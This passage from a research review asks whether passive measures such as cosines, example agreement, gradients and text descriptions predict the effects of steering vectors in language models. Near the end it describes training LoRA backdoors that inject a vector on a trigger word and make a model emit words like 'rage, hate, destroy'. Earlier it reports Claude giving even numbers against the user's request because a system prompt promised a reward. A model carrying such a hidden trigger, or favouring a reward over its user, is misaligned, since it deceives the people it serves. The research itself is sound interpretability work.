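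In Gemma-3 12B, by contrast, the vector from a set of reasoning puzzles made the model mention more hints on MMLU, even though its cosine with the MMLU vector was only 0.04. However, the two vectors came from layers 3 and 10, so the cosine didn't compare edits made at the same layer.

### Reading a cosine against a baseline

A cosine is easier to interpret if we know how similar two estimates of the same direction would be. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) made this comparison in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Kuli built directions for anger, happiness, sadness and surprise by subtracting the average activation on neutral recordings, and used a classifier to rate the emotion in the steered speech.

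Steering towards sadness worked. The classifier gave sadness an average probability of 0.650, compared with 0.448 for real recordings of sad speech. But it rated speech steered towards anger as more likely to be happy (0.328) than angry (0.177), and speech steered towards surprise as much more likely to be happy (0.463) than surprised (0.136).

Kuli then divided the ten speakers in the recordings into two groups and built every direction separately from each group. The two anger directions had a cosine of 0.65, while the cosine between anger and surprise was 0.60. The two happiness directions had a cosine of 0.60, and the cosine between happiness and surprise was 0.59. For sadness, the cosine between the two directions was 0.58 higher than the cosine between sadness and the closest other emotion.

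On its own, 0.60 looks like moderate similarity. But if even two estimates of anger reach only 0.65, then 0.60 is close to the highest value one could expect. If the errors in the two groups are unrelated, a standard correction estimates what the cosine would be without them:

corrected cosine = c_AB / √(c_AA · c_BB)

Here c_AB is the cosine between the two emotions, and c_AA and c_BB are each emotion's cosine with itself across the groups. For anger and surprise, the result is about 0.94.

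The baseline explains why three of the emotions were hard to separate, but not which emotions steering produced. Anger was closest to surprise, yet steering towards anger produced mostly happiness and little surprise (0.084). Happiness had the smallest margin over another emotion, 0.01, but was the only one of the three for which steering mostly produced the intended emotion. Explaining four known results is also easier than predicting new ones.

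The cosine between two directions can fail to predict the effect of steering with them. Kuli estimated the component that the emotion directions share and removed some or all of it from each. When steering towards anger, removing half raised the probability of anger from 0.184 to 0.288 and lowered that of happiness from 0.334 to 0.162. Removing all of it reduced the probability of anger to 0.016, even though the cosine between the anger and happiness directions fell from 0.69 to −0.56. The shared component evidently produced much of the effect of steering towards anger.

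### Agreement among the training examples

Another approach is to examine the examples used to compute a vector. A difference in means is the average of the differences between paired examples, and it represents them well only if they point in similar directions.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues tested this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 multiple-choice datasets and one model, Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering shifted about a third of the answers the wrong way on average, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering had larger effects and shifted fewer answers the wrong way on datasets whose individual activation differences had a higher average cosine with the steering vector. The same was true of datasets in which the two groups of activations were further apart along the steering vector, relative to their spread.

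Braun's later thesis confirms both patterns and adds a way to see how much the examples disagree. In the most steerable datasets, an individual difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable ones more than four times as long. If all the individual differences have length L and an average cosine of c with the steering vector s, then

|s| = cL

because the length of s is the average component of the differences along it. A ratio of two therefore corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.5, and a ratio of four to 0.25. Even in the best datasets, a typical example points about 60° away from the vector that is supposed to represent it.

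Vector length may be a simpler explanation for part of the result. Braun and colleagues added s at its original length, so datasets with little agreement received shorter vectors, which would have smaller effects even if their directions were just as good. Agreement also predicted the share of answers that move the wrong way, which is a fairer measure because changing a vector's length doesn't change the sign of a linear effect.

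One of the thesis's robustness checks is less convincing. Braun also measured the separation between the groups along directions from logistic regression and a related method, and found almost no overlap even in datasets where steering worked badly. But the classifiers were fitted to 1,000 activations in 4,096 dimensions and evaluated on the same activations, so they could have separated them perfectly under almost any labelling.

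The thesis contains something close to an experiment on whether more agreement causes better steering. Adding an instruction that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour to the training prompts made the individual differences agree much more. When the prompts included instructions but no answer, ten pairs were enough in most datasets to produce a vector whose cosine similarity with the 500-pair vector was above 0.95. Yet these vectors steered no better than the others. Using the same instructions in every pair adds the same difference to each, which increases agreement whether or not that difference affects the behaviour. So agreement can help identify behaviours that are easy to steer, but using it to choose between these vectors would not have improved steering.

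In Nguyen and colleagues' experiments, how well a probe detected the behaviour was no better a predictor of the steering effect. In Gemma-3 12B, the hint with the highest probe AUROC, 0.66, had the smallest steering effect, one percentage point. Another hint, with an AUROC of 0.64, had an effect of 18 points. However, all four AUROCs were between 0.61 and 0.66, so they varied too little to show clearly whether AUROC predicts the effect.

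### Gradients and Jacobians

The measures so far leave out the later layers, which determine what a direction does. A gradient includes them. If s(h) is the strength of a behaviour and g is its gradient at h, then for small α

s(h + αv) ≈ s(h) + α(g·v)

The Jacobian J predicts the change in many outputs at once as αJv. For a single output, one backward pass gives the gradient g for one prompt, and predicting the effect of each direction then takes only a dot product. One could rank a million directions this way in less time than steering with a few hundred would take.

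The approximation gets worse as α grows because it ignores curvature. If the true effect is α − α²/8, then at α = 1 the prediction is 1 and the effect is 0.875, but at α = 12 the prediction is 12 and the effect is −6. The gradient can also miss an effect completely. Suppose a unit in a later layer outputs h − 3 when this is positive and zero otherwise. At h = 1 its gradient is zero, but adding 5 to h raises its output to 3. The stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found would cause the same problem on a larger scale. In Tiwari and colleagues' truth experiment, ranking features by gradient also failed to find the ones whose ablation changed the most answers.

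The effect of steering doesn't always grow in proportion to its strength. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on GPQA, Gemma-3 12B mentioned the hint in 47% of its answers without steering, and in 53%, 54% and 53% at strengths of 2.5, 5 and 7.5. If the first increase had continued in a straight line, the rate would have reached 65% at the highest strength.

In the other, Raj had a judge model rate free-form answers from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour. If a vector's effect is linear, reversing the vector should reverse the effect. This held for sycophancy, which scored 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added. But the hallucination score rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whichever way Raj steered, and the refusal score fell both ways. Some of these changes are small enough to be noise, because Raj used only 24 prompts for each behaviour in each model.

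When a judge scores free-form text and the model always picks the most likely token, a small enough push leaves every token the same, so the derivative of the judge's score is zero. Researchers have to differentiate a proxy instead, such as the log odds of a refusal as the first word, and the proxy may not reflect the behaviour of interest.

Even when a gradient predicts well, it doesn't refute the claim that only intervention can tell directions apart. By definition, g·v is the limit of

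(s(h + εv) − s(h)) / ε

as ε shrinks to zero, so it is the result of a very small intervention. It depends on the weights of the later layers, and two models with identical recordings at one layer can have different gradients there. One can make the prediction exact for large α by adding up g·v along the whole path from h to h + αv. But every point on that path except the first is an altered activation, and computing the gradient there means running the rest of the model on it. That is the intervention the gradient was supposed to replace.

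### Descriptions in words

Two recent methods turn vectors into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model together. One copy describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The training rewarded accurate reconstruction, and the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variance in activations.

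The descriptions are often wrong in their details. One description, for a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. Claims about what the model is computing are harder to judge. The post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* does not call even an implausible description false, because it might still describe the computation correctly.

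Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked some descriptions against causal effects. In one test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then reconstructed an activation from the original description and another from the edited one, and steered the model with the difference. The model changed its rhyme about half the time. Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the vector might simply have made that word more likely.

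A second test avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt stated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Claude almost always gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a vector that made odd answers more common than a random vector did.

These are good signs that the descriptions can capture something the model uses, but the evidence comes from steering. The training objective gives no reason to assume that they do so in general. If a behaviour depends on a direction that accounts for 1% of the variance, a description that omits that direction loses at most one percentage point of reconstruction accuracy. *VERS* (2026) uses the same editing procedure to build a fixed steering vector for a small reasoning model, and compares it with a difference-in-means vector by steering with both.

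In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) instead train a model to take a direction and write a text that should produce activations pointing that way. The model's reward is the highest cosine similarity between the direction and the activation at any of the text's last 16 tokens. Anyone can check the text by running the original model on it, which is not possible with a description.

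The test used steering vectors for Qwen3.6-27B. A judge model read eight texts for each vector and chose the concept it represented from ten options. The concept vectors were differences in means for 334 concepts, and the persona vectors had been trained to change the model's answers on 119 behaviours.

| Texts shown to the judge | Concept vectors identified | Persona vectors identified |
|---|---|---|
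| Written by the inverting model | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Natural language autoencoder's descriptions | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| Best matches in 10 million tokens of web text | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| Output of the steered model | 85.6% | 86.8% |
| New examples of the concept | 99.4% | 99.2% |

The right answer in this test is the concept used to build the vector, which may not be what the vector does. For at least 10% of the concept vectors, the judge recognised the concept from the inverting model's texts but not from the steered model's output. The steering strength may have been wrong in those cases, or the vectors may have been better at detecting the concept than at producing it.

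The check with the original model has the same limitation, because it confirms which texts activate a direction but not what adding the direction does. In the earlier toy model, two coordinates always rise together but only the first affects the behaviour. Any text that activates one also activates the other, so the inverting model could return the same texts for both.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues come closest to predicting an effect, using backdoors. They trained 48 small LoRA corrections, each of which adds a fixed vector to the activations when a trigger appears and makes the model produce a few related words, such as "rage, hate, destroy". Given only the added vector, the inverting model identified those words more often than a search of web text did. This is a real test because the effect was known in advance, but the effect is unusually simple. A text can show particular words much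 more directly than it can show refusal or flattery.

### Predicting one test from another

So far, the best predictor of an intervention's effect is the effect of another intervention. Raj chose a layer and strength for each behaviour using one set of questions, then measured the effect on new ones. Across 109 settings, the effects on the two sets had a rank correlation of 0.945 and almost the same average (0.125 and 0.124). Nguyen and colleagues found something similar across datasets. A vector's effect on a new dataset had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of that dataset's own vector, but only 0.22 with the vector's effect on the dataset it came from. When the two vectors' effects on the new dataset were measured on separate questions, the 0.97 fell to 0.75, because some of the correlation came from shared noise.

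Results on one kind of test predict results on another kind less well. Raj allowed only settings that were unlikely to lower scores by more than a fixed limit on three benchmarks of knowledge and common sense, then checked them again on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, 9 of 24 settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit, compared with 40 of 55 when the limit was three points. The settings chosen under the three-point limit lowered accuracy by 10 points on average on GSM8K, a maths benchmark that Raj had not used to choose them.

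The length of the added vector relative to a typical activation, which can be measured without intervening, predicted one side effect well. It had a rank correlation of 0.819 with how much worse the model became at predicting ordinary text. But length can't predict the change in the target behaviour, because the real vectors outperformed nearly all of 20 random directions of the same length in 105 of the 109 settings. They also outperformed nearly all of 20 label-shuffled directions in 79 settings.

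Passive measures are therefore most useful for deciding what to test. Low agreement among the examples suggests that a behaviour may be hard to steer. If the cosine between two behaviours' directions is close to the split-half baseline, steering one may affect the other, so that side effect is worth checking. A description in words can suggest effects that nobody thought to measure, and gradients can narrow a long list of directions. Of these, only gradients could replace a test, and only for pushes small enough that the effect stays linear. For passive measures to do the same, a study would have to show that they can rank several directions for the same behaviour in a model not used to develop them, and none of these studies attempted that.
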